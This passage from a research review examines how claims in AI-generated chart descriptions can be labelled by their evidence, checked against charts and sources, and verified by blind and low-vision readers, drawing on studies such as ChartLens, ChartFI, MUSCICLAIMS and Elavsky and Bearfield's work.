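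Probes are further from practical use. Brink and colleagues examined short factual answers centred on a name, and report that their method struggles without one. A sentence about two lines converging has no such name. Each model also needs its own probe, and outsiders can't read the internal states of GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. The experiments with blue strawberries found both the pictured colour and the remembered one inside multimodal models, which suggests the approach could extend to images, but those questions also had one-word answers.

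A model's labels could agree well with those of human annotators even if the model couldn't observe where its claims came from. An explanation such as "because of the pandemic" looks like background knowledge to any reader, so a model could label it correctly just by recognizing the type of sentence. One test would be to give a second model the same evidence and the description without its labels. If the second model labelled the claims as accurately as the first, the test would provide no evidence that writing a claim helps a model identify its source. A developer could then leave the labelling to a separate system that has the evidence and judges only what that evidence supports.

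## How should claims be labelled by their evidence?

A separate labelling system could avoid some of the errors that models make about their own claims, but it would still need good labels. The categories should not overlap, and the system needs a rule for sentences that rest on more than one kind of evidence. The labels should also separate a claim's source from its certainty and point to something a reader can inspect. Several recent schemes for labelling model output meet some of these requirements, as do some older rules for human writers.

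### Categories that do not overlap

The three labels in *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* overlap on arithmetic, since the total of a column fits both DIRECT and DERIVED. *PAGR* (2026), a proposed framework for retrieving facts for language models, avoids this by defining each category to exclude the others. Let *E* be the statements that the supplied evidence directly supports, and let Cl<sub>*T*</sub>(*E*) be *E* together with everything that a fixed set of rules *T* can derive from it. Every statement then has one of three statuses:

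| Status | Statements it covers |
|---|---|
| Base | *E* |
| Derived | Cl<sub>*T*</sub>(*E*) \ *E*, each with a valid record of its derivation |
| Hypothesis | Everything else, including whatever a language model proposes without such a derivation |

A total is labelled base if the table prints it and derived if someone has to add up the rows. Anyone who has the evidence and the rules can check the label, because it doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the statement.

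*PAGR* works on formal statements, but chart descriptions are in ordinary language. A program could classify "deaths rose sharply" as derived only after someone had written a rule for how steep a line must be to count as sharp.

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a format for recording the evidence behind a model's output, applies its labelling rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a claim determines its label. A claim that fits several rules therefore gets only one label, but the labels are useful only if the order makes sense to the reader.

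### Sentences that rest on more than one thing

Rashkin and colleagues treat mixed sentences strictly. Their annotators compared a model's text with its source and failed the whole text if any part of it was unsupported. They also failed text that left out important context or was misleadingly worded. This works well for comparing systems, but a reader of a failed chart description wouldn't know which part to distrust. Rashkin and colleagues accept that some uses need finer judgments.

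An alternative is to split the sentence and label each part. If readers may see a part separately, it must make sense alone. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators check this first, without seeing the source, because people who can see it tend to fill in gaps.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually called ICD 203, lets intelligence analysts combine underlying information with their own assumptions and judgments but requires them to distinguish the information from the rest. An *assumption* is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a *judgment* is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

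By these definitions, "COVID-19 caused the spike in deaths" is a judgment. The information is that death rates rose when they did, and the main assumption is that they would not have risen as much without the pandemic. None of Eliza and Rahman's three labels covers that assumption, although a sceptical reader would most want to examine it.

### Source and certainty

SPECULATIVE describes where a claim came from, but the word suggests that the claim is doubtful. One version of the rules in the *Knowledge Layer Model* applies the same label to claims with an evidence score below 0.05, so there it indicates how much evidence a claim has, not whether the claim came from outside the input.

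ODNI separates likelihood from confidence as well. Likelihood describes how probable an event is, and analysts express it with fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "almost certain" for 95–99%. Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A chart description could make the same distinction, because there may be excellent grounds for giving an explanation about an even chance of being right.

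Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built a system that records source and confidence separately and then uses both to decide how firmly to word an answer. The system assigns the source type according to which route produced the answer, so the model doesn't have to report it. The rules are as follows:

| Source of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
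| The model's own knowledge | Decline to answer | Tentative | Plain statement |
| A retrieved document | Tentative | Fairly firm | Plain statement |
| An inference from other facts | Decline to answer | Tentative | Fairly firm |
| Something the user said | Tentative | Fairly firm | Fairly firm |

Although a claim's source affects its wording, a reader can't infer the source from the wording. When confidence is high, the system words a claim from the model's memory as plainly as one from a retrieved document. A model confident that COVID-19 was the cause would therefore say so without qualification, and the reader would see no sign that the claim was background knowledge, which source labels are supposed to mark.

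The tests also show that certainty labels can be unreliable. Cochinescu measured confidence in two ways and calculated how often each ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 41% when confidence came from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, and 66% when it came from how often repeated answers agreed. Adding source types did not produce the improvement he had specified in advance. The model had only half a billion parameters and the test covered 60 facts, so larger models may do better. But readers can at least check a source label against the evidence, which they can't do with a single confidence score.

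### Something to inspect

Eliza and Rahman write that the value of source labels would depend on whether users can inspect the evidence behind them, such as a table row, a passage in a caption or an outside source. Readers have to trust a label that reads only DERIVED, but if it also names the table row, they can check the claim themselves or have a program check it.

Naming a source doesn't establish that it supports the claim, however. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record the evidence behind AI agents' work, distinguishes citation from support, which people often treat as the same. (Yiqi Wang is not the Wang who led the work on *ChartFI*.) A source is *cited* if the system presents it as support for a claim. The claim is *supported* only if someone or something has judged that the source backs it. Relevant evidence that was available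 but does not appear in the answer is *omitted*.

The survey grades links between claims and evidence by how they were made. *Instrumented* links come from logs kept by the software that runs the model, such as a record that the software supplied a particular table. *Inferred* links come from a person or a model that examines the output afterwards. *Declared* links are the system's own reports, which the survey ranks as the weakest. All the source labels in Eliza and Rahman's study are declared. Logging can't replace these labels. A log can show that the model received the table, but someone still has to judge whether the table supports the sentence.

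Content can come from a source that doesn't support it, which the survey calls an "attributable hallucination". Gemini's claim that Japan's falling death rates reflected universal healthcare is arguably an example, and Gemini labelled it DERIVED. DERIVED should therefore mean that the claim follows from the evidence, not just that the model started from something on the chart.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) recommends storing the source of each claim as structured data, because a model can make up a source in text as easily as anything else. A stored pointer to a table row may still be wrong, but the mistake is easier to find because a program can check whether the row exists and contains the same number.

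### The COVID-19 sentence, step by step

Eliza and Rahman's chart of female death rates has six panels, one per age, with lines for the world, India, the United States and Japan. Given only the image, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that "a sharp spike in mortality is visible in 2020–2021", particularly in the panels for ages 65 and 80. In the same sentence, it added that the spike "represents the global impact of the COVID-19 pandemic". A single SPECULATIVE label covered both statements.

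The existing schemes would handle this sentence in quite different ways:

| Scheme | Result |
|---|---|
| The three labels | SPECULATIVE for the whole sentence, as Gemini chose |
| Rashkin and colleagues | The whole sentence fails, because the chart doesn't support the cause |
| ICD 203 | The spike is information and the cause is a judgment, with its main assumption stated |
| *PAGR* | The spike is base or derived if the rules cover it, and the cause is a hypothesis |
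| Cochinescu | The wording of the cause depends on the model's confidence, and may be a plain statement |

A scheme made for chart descriptions could combine their better features. The five labels below are an illustration, not an established standard. The person or program labelling a claim goes through the questions in order and stops at the first "yes".

| Order | Question | Label | What the label has to name |
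|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the claim need outside knowledge for which the description gives no source? | Uncited model knowledge | The fact that there is no source |
| 2 | Does it need an outside source that the description cites? | Cited outside source | The source and the passage |
| 3 | Does it need arithmetic? | Calculation | The inputs and the operation |
| 4 | Does it need a caption, alt text or other supplied text? | Accompanying text | The passage |
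| 5 | None of these | Chart or data | The panel and line, or the table row |

The order starts with the basis that is hardest for a reader to check. What any ordinary reader knows, such as that "GOOG" means Google, doesn't count as outside knowledge, in keeping with Rashkin and colleagues' test.

The first step is to split the sentence into parts that each make sense alone:

- **Observation:** Death rates for women aged 65 and 80 rose sharply in 2020–2021.
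- **Explanation:** The COVID-19 pandemic caused the 2020–2021 rise in death rates among women aged 65 and 80.

The observation relies only on the image, so its label is "chart", with a pointer to the panels for ages 65 and 80. The label should also name the lines, and the models' descriptions differ on these. Given the same image, GPT-5.4 described the recent spikes as clearest for India and weaker for the world. Gemini, in its run with the withheld-context prompt, listed India, the United States and the global average. Gemini's original sentence named no line, so it could not have revealed the disagreement about the United States.

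*Knowledization* (2026), a framework for controlling which claims a system may make, offers a useful test for the explanation. Observations can establish whether a claim is true only if it is true in every possible state of the world that would produce them, or false in every one. The same lines could have appeared if severe heat or conflict had raised death rates in those years, so the chart can't establish that COVID-19 was the cause.

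Under this test, the chart establishes only that *recorded* death rates rose. Reporting disruptions, which GPT-5.4 also mentioned, could raise the recorded rate without any more deaths.

The chart context doesn't provide a better basis for the explanation. When given both the context and the image, GPT-5.4 wrote that the supplied material did not identify the cause of the fluctuations. The answer to question 1 is therefore "yes", and the label is "uncited model knowledge". The label would change to "cited outside source" if the description cited, for example, an official estimate of COVID-19 deaths by age in the countries shown. Citing an article that reports only that a pandemic began in 2020 would not support the explanation.

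Neither part needs a calculation, but a reader might want to know how large the rise was. If *r*<sub>2019</sub> and *r*<sub>2021</sub> are the rates for those years, the proportional rise is

(*r*<sub>2021</sub> − *r*<sub>2019</sub>) / *r*<sub>2019</sub>

The supplied table covers only 2023, so it contains neither of the two rates needed to calculate this figure. A system required to name its inputs would have to estimate both rates from the image or leave the figure out.

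Another claim about the same data shows why the inputs matter. Given the table without the image, Gemini wrote that infant death rates in Angola or Benin were more than 15 times higher than in Australia or Austria. It labelled this DERIVED and noted that it had calculated the ratios, but it didn't print them. The rates per 1,000 are 45.32 for Angola, 49.51 for Benin, 3.07 for Australia and 2.38 for Austria. Three of the four pairs give ratios between 16 and 21, but Angola's rate is only about 14.8 times Australia's. If the label had included the ratios, a reader could have seen the exception.

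### What splitting gains and loses

Gemini labelled its COVID-19 sentence SPECULATIVE, so a reader who skipped speculative claims would miss both the explanation and the spike, which is visible on the chart. Splitting the sentence would let that reader keep the spike. GPT-5.4 came closer to separating the two, describing the spikes in a sentence labelled DERIVED and discussing possible causes in another labelled SPECULATIVE. But the second sentence also included the remark that the chart alone does not identify the cause, which is a fact about the chart.

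Splitting a claim into parts adds more words when each part has to make sense on its own. The unsplit sentence "Death rates for women aged 65 and 80 rose sharply in 2020–2021 because of COVID-19" has 15 words. The two independent sentences above have 28, mostly because the second repeats the subject of the first. If the parts always stay together, the second can shrink to "COVID-19 was the likely cause", for a total of 17, but a reader who saw only the second sentence would not know what COVID-19 had caused.

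The timing of the rise and the ages affected are part of the reason to suspect COVID-19. A label that mentions only the model's knowledge also hides this, which makes the explanation look less connected to the chart than it is. The description could restore the connection by adding a sentence such as "The timing and the ages fit what is known about COVID-19". But that sentence also needs outside knowledge, so it would get the same label as the explanation and make the description even longer. The label could instead list everything the claim rests on, as ICD 203's definition of a judgment suggests. It would then read "chart, plus general knowledge with no source given". This is more accurate, but a program that filters or counts claims would still need the single label from the ordered questions.

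Splitting every sentence this finely would make a description tedious. The split matters most where a sentence moves from what happened to why, because a reader can easily assume the chart also shows the cause.

### Tags, sections or wording

A description can convey these labels in at least three ways. Inline tags are the most precise:

> Death rates for women aged 65 and 80 rose sharply in 2020–2021 [chart: panels for ages 65 and 80]. COVID-19 was the likely cause [general knowledge: no source given].

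This example takes 29 words, 12 of them in the tags. Like Eliza and Rahman's prompt, it puts each tag after its claim, which is reasonable for readers who can see the whole line. Screen reader users hear the claim before learning what it is based on, so putting the tag first would probably serve them better.

Separate sections need fewer labels, since one heading covers many claims. A screen-reader user can also skip a section called "Possible explanations". But a heading mislabels any claim placed in the wrong section. The sections in Eliza and Rahman's study all mixed supported claims with outside knowledge, but they were organized by topic, and sections organized by evidence should separate the two better. Sections can also put an explanation far from the feature it explains. When Gemini had both the image and the context, it described the spike in one section and gave the cause in another,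 where it had to describe the spike again.

Ordinary wording is the least intrusive:

> The chart shows that death rates for women aged 65 and 80 rose sharply in 2020–2021. From general knowledge, COVID-19 is the likely cause.

This has 24 words and needs no key. "The chart shows" is also close to "According to *P*" in Rashkin and colleagues' test, so using it wrongly is a plain error that someone can check. The more natural phrase "a likely reason is" expresses how probable the explanation is but not where it came from, which could be the caption, a cited report or the model's memory. Adding "from general knowledge" gives the source, so "likely" can be used only for probability.

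Labels written into the sentences can't easily include a table row or a link for every claim, and a program can't reliably use them to filter claims. But a developer can offer more than one form. If the system stores each label as structured data, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* recommends, it can show the same description with tags for an editor, in sections for someone who wants only the facts, and in plain sentences for everyone else. Alt text holds only plain text, so the source has to be stated in the sentence or it will be lost. We can't determine from the design of the labels how readers will respond to any of these forms.

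## How can a claim be checked against the chart?

When a label links a claim to a panel or table row, a person or program can look there and decide whether the claim holds. Researchers have automated both steps, mostly for short answers and claims from scientific papers rather than whole chart descriptions. Their systems catch many misread values and trends, but checking an explanation of why a line rose requires evidence from outside the chart.

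### Finding the marks behind a claim

The first step is to find the bars, slices or points in the chart that support a finished answer. *ChartLens* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) calls this *post-hoc fine-grained visual attribution*. Because the method starts from the finished answer, it works with any model, but the marks it finds are ones that could support the answer and may not be the ones the model used.

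Their system, also called ChartLens, works in two stages:

1. **Outline the marks.** For a bar chart, a program converts the image to black and white, traces the outlines and separates the bars by colour. It unrolls a pie chart into a strip, where the borders between slices are easier to detect. A general image-segmentation model then cleans up the outlines. For a line chart, another model traces each line, and the program cuts it into segments of equal width.
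2. **Choose among them.** The program prints a label on each mark and shows the result to GPT-4o. The model first judges whether the answer agrees with the chart, then lists the labels of the marks that support it.

The researchers tested the choice of marks on 1,244 questions with known answers. For bars and slices, a chosen region counted as correct if its *intersection over union* with the true region was at least 0.9. This is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. If *D* is the set of regions the system chose and *G* is the correct set, then

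*P* = |*D* ∩ *G*| / |*D*|, *R* = |*D* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Precision, *P*, falls when the system marks too much, and recall, *R*, falls when it misses something. F1 is high only if both are high. The table gives scores out of 100 for ChartLens and for GPT-4o working alone to give coordinates.

| Charts | Source | ChartLens F1 | GPT-4o alone F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | Airline financial filings | 69.3 | 22.8 |
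| Bar | PlotQA, synthetic charts of public data | 34.7 | 3.3 |
| Bar | ChartQA, published charts | 64.1 | 7.8 |
| Pie | ChartQA | 48.6 | 7.2 |

PlotQA was probably the hardest because its answers depend on 2.4 marks on average and up to 12, while each airline answer depends on one. On line charts, the correct region is a single point, so the researchers measured what share of the points a system found and how much of the chart it selected. ChartLens found between 52% and 78% of the points while selecting 1% to 10% of the chart. A competing system found 95% of the points on the airline charts, but it selected 63% of the image to do so, which would hardly help a reader.

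ChartLens can't point to a title, label or caption, because it handles only graphical marks. It also treats an answer as a single unit, although many answers involve several steps. *RADAR* (Rani, Garimella and colleagues, 2025) links each step of a calculation to its own region of the chart. In one example, the answer 5,478 is the product of 66, the median of the blue bars, and 83, which comes from the green bars. Highlighting all these bars at once would not show a reader which bars each number came from.

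Attributing each step also helps because a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100 chart questions, annotators judged 96% of its answers correct but only 75% of its reasoning. The annotators agreed closely on whether the reasoning was sound, but less on where the evidence was. The boxes they drew for the same answer had an intersection over union of 0.52 on line charts and 0.58 on bar charts, which rose to 0.56 and 0.65 when they drew boxes for each step. Many of these boxes would fall below ChartLens's 0.9 threshold, so letting people choose among outlined marks is probably better than asking them to draw boxes.

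Even perfect attribution can mislead readers when a claim goes beyond the chart. If a system is asked for the evidence behind "COVID-19 caused the spike in deaths", it could correctly highlight the spike, and a reader might take the highlighted area as proof of the cause.

### Asking a model or running code

After finding the relevant part of the chart, a checker must decide whether it supports the claim. Wang and colleagues compared four procedures for computing the faithfulness score in *ChartFI*. Each procedure either used the whole description or first split it into separate points, and either asked a model to compare the text with the chart image or had a model extract the data from the image and write code to test the text.

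They tried all four on 16 descriptions containing 938 points, which two of the researchers had labelled by hand. Showing a model the image and the whole description worked best, catching 88% of the errors with an F1 of 0.91. These two figures imply that about 94% of the points it flagged were errors. Running code on separate points caught only 73% of the errors.

The researchers sorted the failures into five types:

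| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Omission | The checker overlooks a mistake in the description |
| Extraction loss | Breaking the text into points drops a detail |
| Misjudgment | The model misreads the chart or reasons badly about it |
| Data extraction error | The model extracts wrong values, so the code uses a faulty table |
| Code logic error | The code runs but applies the wrong test |

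Extraction loss explains why breaking the text up did not help. The system stored each point about statistics or trends as a record with six fields, and it could describe a trend only by a direction such as INCREASE, DECREASE or PEAK. If a description said that sales "significantly increase" when they had barely moved, the record kept only the increase. The chart did show an increase, so the checker missed the error. The record format seems to have caused this more than the splitting did, since records of distributions kept the degree, as in HIGHLY CLUSTERED. A system that split the text but kept the original wording might avoid the problem.

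Code logic errors made up 20.3% of all failures, although only the two code-based procedures could make them. In one example, the code accepted a claim about a cluster if a single point lay in the right area. Data extraction errors arise only when the checker has to read the values from the image. If the supplied evidence includes the data table, code can use it directly, so this comparison doesn't show that a model's judgment is better than code in that case. Sixteen descriptions are also too few to settle the ranking, since many of the 938 points come from the same text.

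*SciLens* (Yueming Wang, 2026) splits claims in a way that keeps more of their meaning. It separates a claim's central empirical parts from its background parts, and matches each central part to table cells or features of a figure. It also checks the claim's qualifiers and scope. It calls the claim supported only if the evidence establishes every central part.

That rule is risky for chart descriptions. If the system treated "because the main hall closed" as background to "visits fell in November", it would pass the sentence without checking the cause. A checker for chart descriptions should judge the background parts separately.

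### How well do models judge claims?

Models judge claims less reliably from charts than from tables. In *Format Matters*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 162 claims about 70 tables in computer science papers and used a program to draw each table as four kinds of chart. Twelve open models then judged whether the table or chart supported or refuted each claim. A second set had 152 claims that researchers wrote about 76 existing charts, and included the data behind those charts. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "refuted", on a scale of 0 to 100.

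| Model | First set: table | First set: chart | First set: both | Second set: table | Second set: chart | Second set: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 56.7 | 33.4 | 37.1 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 42.8 |

On each set, 11 of the 12 models did better with tables than with charts. Two master's students judged 50 claims from the first set and scored 94.0 with tables and 96.0 with charts, so the claims themselves weren't the difficulty. For the best models, the gap between tables and charts was much smaller on the second set, whose charts people had designed as charts. LLaVA-v1.6-34B scored 33.3 on those charts, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time, since half the claims were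 true and half false.

All 12 models did better with both the chart and its data table than with the chart alone, so a developer who has the data should give it to the checker, even if readers will see only the chart. The gap may be smaller for newer models.

Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not Routed*, tested whether three of these models had failed to take in the chart or had failed to use it. They trained probes to predict the correct verdict on the same 162 claims from each model's internal state. One probe used the state averaged over the whole input, and another used only the state at the last position, where the model begins its answer. When the evidence was a basic bar chart, the probes for Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 88.9 with the average and 72.2 at the last position, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the evidence was a table, the last-position probe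 scored 83.4.

The researchers conclude that the models encode the relevant information from the chart but don't use it in their answers. For InternVL3-8B, a probe classified 82.7% of claims about basic bar charts correctly, while the model's own answers were correct for 56.2%. Asking models to describe the chart before judging the claim did not reliably help. It raised InternVL3-8B's macro-F1 by 4.6 points but lowered the scores of the two Qwen models by 13.5 and 3.3 points.

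The probe results call for some caution. Kumar and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal, and they used the test claims to choose the best layer for each result. They also held out one claim at a time, but the 162 claims share 70 tables, so other claims about the same chart often remained in the training data. A probe could have learned to recognize the chart and relied on their labels. Probes trained on the claim text alone scored only 58 to 67, but this doesn't rule out that possibility because their input didn't include the chart. Holding out all the claims about a chart together would be a better test.

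Knowing how a test was built can also inflate a system's score. In *SciClaimEval*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,664 samples from 180 papers and created refuted claims by altering the table or figure instead of the text. In a later competition, systems could see which two versions of the evidence belonged together and that only one supported the claim. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* that the best systems judged 98.1% of pairs correctly, but the top six all used the pairing. The best system that judged each item on its own scored 73.8%, which is 24.3 points lower. Wang reports 63.1% for SciLens on the development set. The lower figures are a better guide to practical use because a chart description doesn't come with an altered version of its chart.

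### Observations and inferences in one claim

The claims in *MUSCICLAIMS* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) are closer to the mixed sentences in chart descriptions, because some combine an observation with an inference that requires knowledge of the field. For example, a figure may show that cells grew more slowly after treatment, while the claim may also include the inference that the drug blocked a particular growth signal.

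The researchers took 505 claims from papers in biology, chemistry and physics, edited each one to contradict its figure, and paired each original with an unrelated figure from the same paper. This gave 1,515 items for models to classify as support, contradict or neutral. The best of the 12 models, o3 and o4-mini, reached an F1 of 0.72. Many of the others labeled too many claims as supported. GPT-4o, answering without reasoning first, correctly labeled 93% of the supported claims but only 23% of the contradicted ones.

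Finding the evidence first helped only if the model found the right evidence. On the biology claims, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.47 when it had to name the relevant panels before reasoning. In a smaller test of 101 items, the models did better when given only the correct panels.

For the biology claims, the researchers also recorded whether an edit changed the observation or the inference. The table shows how often models changed their verdict after an edit.

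| Model | No reasoning: observation | No reasoning: inference | With reasoning: observation | With reasoning: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 13% | 20% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 30% | 7% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 50% | 47% | 54% |
| InternVL3-38B | 67% | 72% | 60% | 39% |

Models mostly detected a changed inference at least as often as a changed observation, but they may have relied on the usual conclusions in the field rather than on the figure. GPT-4o scored 0.50 on the biology claims with only the caption and 0.52 with the caption and the figure, so many of its correct verdicts may not have depended on the figure.

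The test's own labels are a bigger obstacle to using it for source labels. Lal and colleagues kept claims they considered clearly supported by the figure and relied on the published papers for sound evidence, so an inference that experts would draw counts as supported. A model that did well on this test might mark "COVID-19 caused the spike" as supported by a chart of death rates, although the chart alone can't establish it.

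### What a chart can say about a cause

Every explanation of a pattern assumes that the pattern exists. "COVID-19 caused the rise in US death rates in 2020–2021" is false if the US line is flat in those years, even if rates rose elsewhere. Timing can also count against an explanation, since a rise that began in 2018 can't have started with COVID-19. These checks are worth doing first because they are quick and can rule out an explanation.

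Passing them doesn't establish the cause. Let *C* be the proposed explanation, *A* an alternative such as severe heat, and *D* the pattern on the chart. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two explanations once someone has seen the chart:

*P*(*C* | *D*) / *P*(*A* | *D*) = [*P*(*D* | *C*) / *P*(*D* | *A*)] × [*P*(*C*) / *P*(*A*)]

The last ratio is the odds before seeing the chart, which come from other knowledge. The ratio before it compares how well the two explanations predict the pattern. If both predict much the same rise, that ratio is close to 1 and the chart hardly changes the odds. A more detailed chart can change them. For example, monthly data with winter peaks would count against heat, but the result would still depend partly on knowledge that isn't in the chart.

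A checker therefore needs an outside source that supports this specific claim about these data. Take the claim that visits to the town museum fell in November because the main hall closed. A dated notice establishes that the hall closed, but not that the closure kept people away. A study of other museums may show that closures usually reduce attendance, but it doesn't cover this museum. If the museum's annual report attributes the fall to the closure, it supports the claim directly, though a careful reader might still ask how the museum knew, since it may have been guessing.

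The place, period, group and measure all have to match the chart's. A report on deaths among men in 2020 doesn't explain a chart of women's death rates in 2021 without further argument.

### Systems that look outside the chart

People who make charts often add outside information too. *A Qualitative Analysis of Common Practices in Annotations* (2023) sorts chart annotations into internal ones taken directly from the data, derived ones calculated from it, and external ones from anywhere else. External annotations appeared in 994 charts, about 53% of the collection. They include the chart-maker's own knowledge, so an external annotation may not have a source that a reader can inspect.

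Some systems find such material automatically. Contextifier takes a financial news article and charts the price of the stock that the article mentions most. It then chooses which headlines to place on the chart, and where, based on how relevant the wording is, how many people viewed the article and how prominent each peak is. NewsViews works from collections of news articles and data tables. *Natural Language Generation for Visualizations* (2024), a survey that covers both systems, describes research on automatic text annotation of charts as relatively limited.

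*Almanac* (2023) presents a tool that recommends news headlines for charts of data over time. In its main example, a user supplies a chart of Tesla's share price and gets ranked headlines for the chart's notable points and trends. Chart-makers can also mark other features by hand, and they decide what to publish.

A headline is better evidence than a model's unsourced explanation because it has a date and a reader can look it up. But a headline from the week of a price fall shows only that the event it reports happened that week. To support a causal claim, the system would also need to look for a passage that attributes the fall to the event and compare that explanation with others. The search terms also affect which causes the system finds. A search for "COVID-19 deaths 2020" will mostly return pages about COVID-19, while a search for why death rates rose that year can also return pages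 about other causes.

### Matching the check to the claim

No single check suits every sentence in a description. The procedure below is a suggestion that combines the methods above, and the whole sequence was not tested in these studies. The first step is to separate what a sentence says happened from its explanation of why, keeping words such as "significantly" and a copy of the original sentence.

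| Claim | Check | If the check fails or finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A value, count or calculation, with the data table supplied | Run code on the table, matching the category and unit as well as the number | Correct the claim |
| A value, with only the image | Find the mark and read it against the axis | Give an approximate value or leave it out |
| A trend or comparison | Show a model the image, the table if there is one, and the whole description | Correct the direction or the degree |
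| A statement from a caption or story | Compare it with the exact passage | Correct it or remove the citation |
| A cause or consequence | Check the pattern it assumes, then look for an outside source | Remove it if the pattern is absent; if only the source is missing, label it as uncited model knowledge |

Code that checks a claim needs a margin of error that suits the data. The number check in Eliza and Rahman's study lacks a suitable margin and would accept 0.37 in place of 0.63. When the code and the model disagree, a person should decide, because the cause could be a faulty test, a misread image or an error in the table.

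Suppose a description of the museum chart reads "Visits fell sharply in November, to their lowest level of the year, because the main hall closed." A program can use the data table to check whether November was the lowest month and calculate the change from October. Since "sharply" has no fixed threshold, the description could give the percentage instead. If visits did fall, the checker searches for a source on the cause. The explanation keeps the label "uncited model knowledge" unless the checker can cite the annual report, which changes the label to "cited outside source". If the table shows that visits rose in November, the checker can reject the explanation without searching, because there was no fall to explain.

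## Do labels and evidence links help readers judge what to trust?

Checking can correct a misread value before anyone reads the description, but it leaves many explanations in place with a label such as "uncited model knowledge", and readers have to decide how far to trust them. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman did not test their labels with blind and low-vision (BLV) readers, and left future studies to examine whether source labels, citations and evidence links help people understand and verify a description without adding unnecessary burden. None of the studies below tested source labels on chart descriptions with BLV readers either. The closest evidence is on how blind people check what AI systems tell them, and how researchers responded to an interface that linked a model's claims to scientific papers.

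### When a reader cannot check the picture

*Playing telephone with generative models* (Elavsky and Bearfield, 2025) defines two terms for the position of a blind person who asks a model about a chart. A system creates a *verification disability* if it gives people information without adequate means to test it and adjust their trust in it. The term follows the social model of disability, which locates disability in the barriers around a person rather than in their body. A sighted person can therefore have a verification disability too, for example when an automated report describes a chart without showing it. The result is *compelled reliance*, in which people have no reasonable alternative to trusting the model entirely.

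Readers end up having to rely on models partly because models are usually right. Suppose 19 of a model's 20 statements about a chart are correct, and the reader can't tell which one is wrong. Rejecting all 20 would avoid one error but lose 19 correct statements, so the reader does better to accept them all, including the wrong one. A label can help only if it helps the reader tell correct statements from wrong ones.

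Elavsky and Bearfield illustrated what can go wrong using a chart that Elavsky had made in 2017 about money lost to theft in the United States. They asked a model to describe the chart, had a fresh chat draw a new chart from the description, and repeated both steps. By the end of a chain that used only Claude Sonnet 4, robbery had changed from $0.34 billion to $0.5 billion, car theft from $3.8 billion to $4 billion, burglary from $4.1 billion to $4.5 billion, and larceny from $5.3 billion to $5.5 billion. Wage theft, which the original gave as ">19" because the estimate was a lower bound, had become 19. GPT-4o turned ">19" into 19.1, which is more precise than anything in the source.

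The chart also had a typing error, crediting some of the data to "EPF" instead of EPI, the Economic Policy Institute. When the researchers asked for a description for a blind person, both models named the source as the "Economic Policy Foundation". A sighted reader could look at the chart and find only three letters, while a blind reader would receive an organization's full name, which seems reliable. Both models also left significant information out of the version for a blind reader. When questioned, they responded that alt text should be short, although the researchers had asked for a description, not alt text.

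Elavsky and Bearfield call these observations preliminary. They used one chart and set out to provoke failures, so their examples can't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Newer models may also make fewer of them.

Some BLV people already rely on models for tasks where mistakes could do harm. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025) reports a preliminary analysis of 60 diary entries by six users of an app that interprets images with a multimodal model. They rated its interpretations 3.75 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average, and trusted it for advice on medicine doses. Such a rating doesn't show whether the app earned that trust, because someone with no other way to read a medicine label may trust it for lack of a better choice.

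### How blind users catch errors

Blind users do check what AI apps tell them, however. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023 about apps that read text, identify products or describe scenes. One participant had low vision and the others were totally blind. All used Microsoft's Seeing AI, and seven also used Be My AI, which ran on GPT-4. The researchers found four main ways that participants checked an app's output, and each has a rough equivalent for charts.

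| Method | Example from the interviews | Possible equivalent for a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Try the app where the answer is already known | Be My AI listed tequila brands that a participant knew their regular bar didn't sell | Ask about a chart whose data the reader knows |
| Use other senses | An app suggested an ice pop, but the participant could feel a pack of corn on the cob | Listen to the data as tones or read them in braille |
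| Ask a sighted person | A teacher asked colleagues whether the staff room really had a vending machine | Ask someone to look at the chart |
| Use another device or app | A participant rang the office extension that Be My AI had read out, and reached the school counsellor | Compare the answer with the data table or another model's answer |

The third column is an extrapolation, because the interviews were not about charts. It also has an important gap when it comes to checking causes. All four methods can test whether deaths rose in 2020, but hearing the data as rising tones doesn't explain why they rose. A sighted friend can't see the cause in the chart either, but can point out that the chart doesn't give one.

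Participants found some errors easy to catch because the output made no sense. Text-recognition software often misreads "m" as "rn", so one participant was used to hearing "dot corn" at the end of web addresses and corrected it without thinking. Fluent errors are harder to notice. Another participant's work document had the date 10/01, meaning 10 January, but Seeing AI announced that the paperwork was due by October 1st. The announcement sounded reasonable, and the participant couldn't tell from it that the app had interpreted the figures instead of just reading them.

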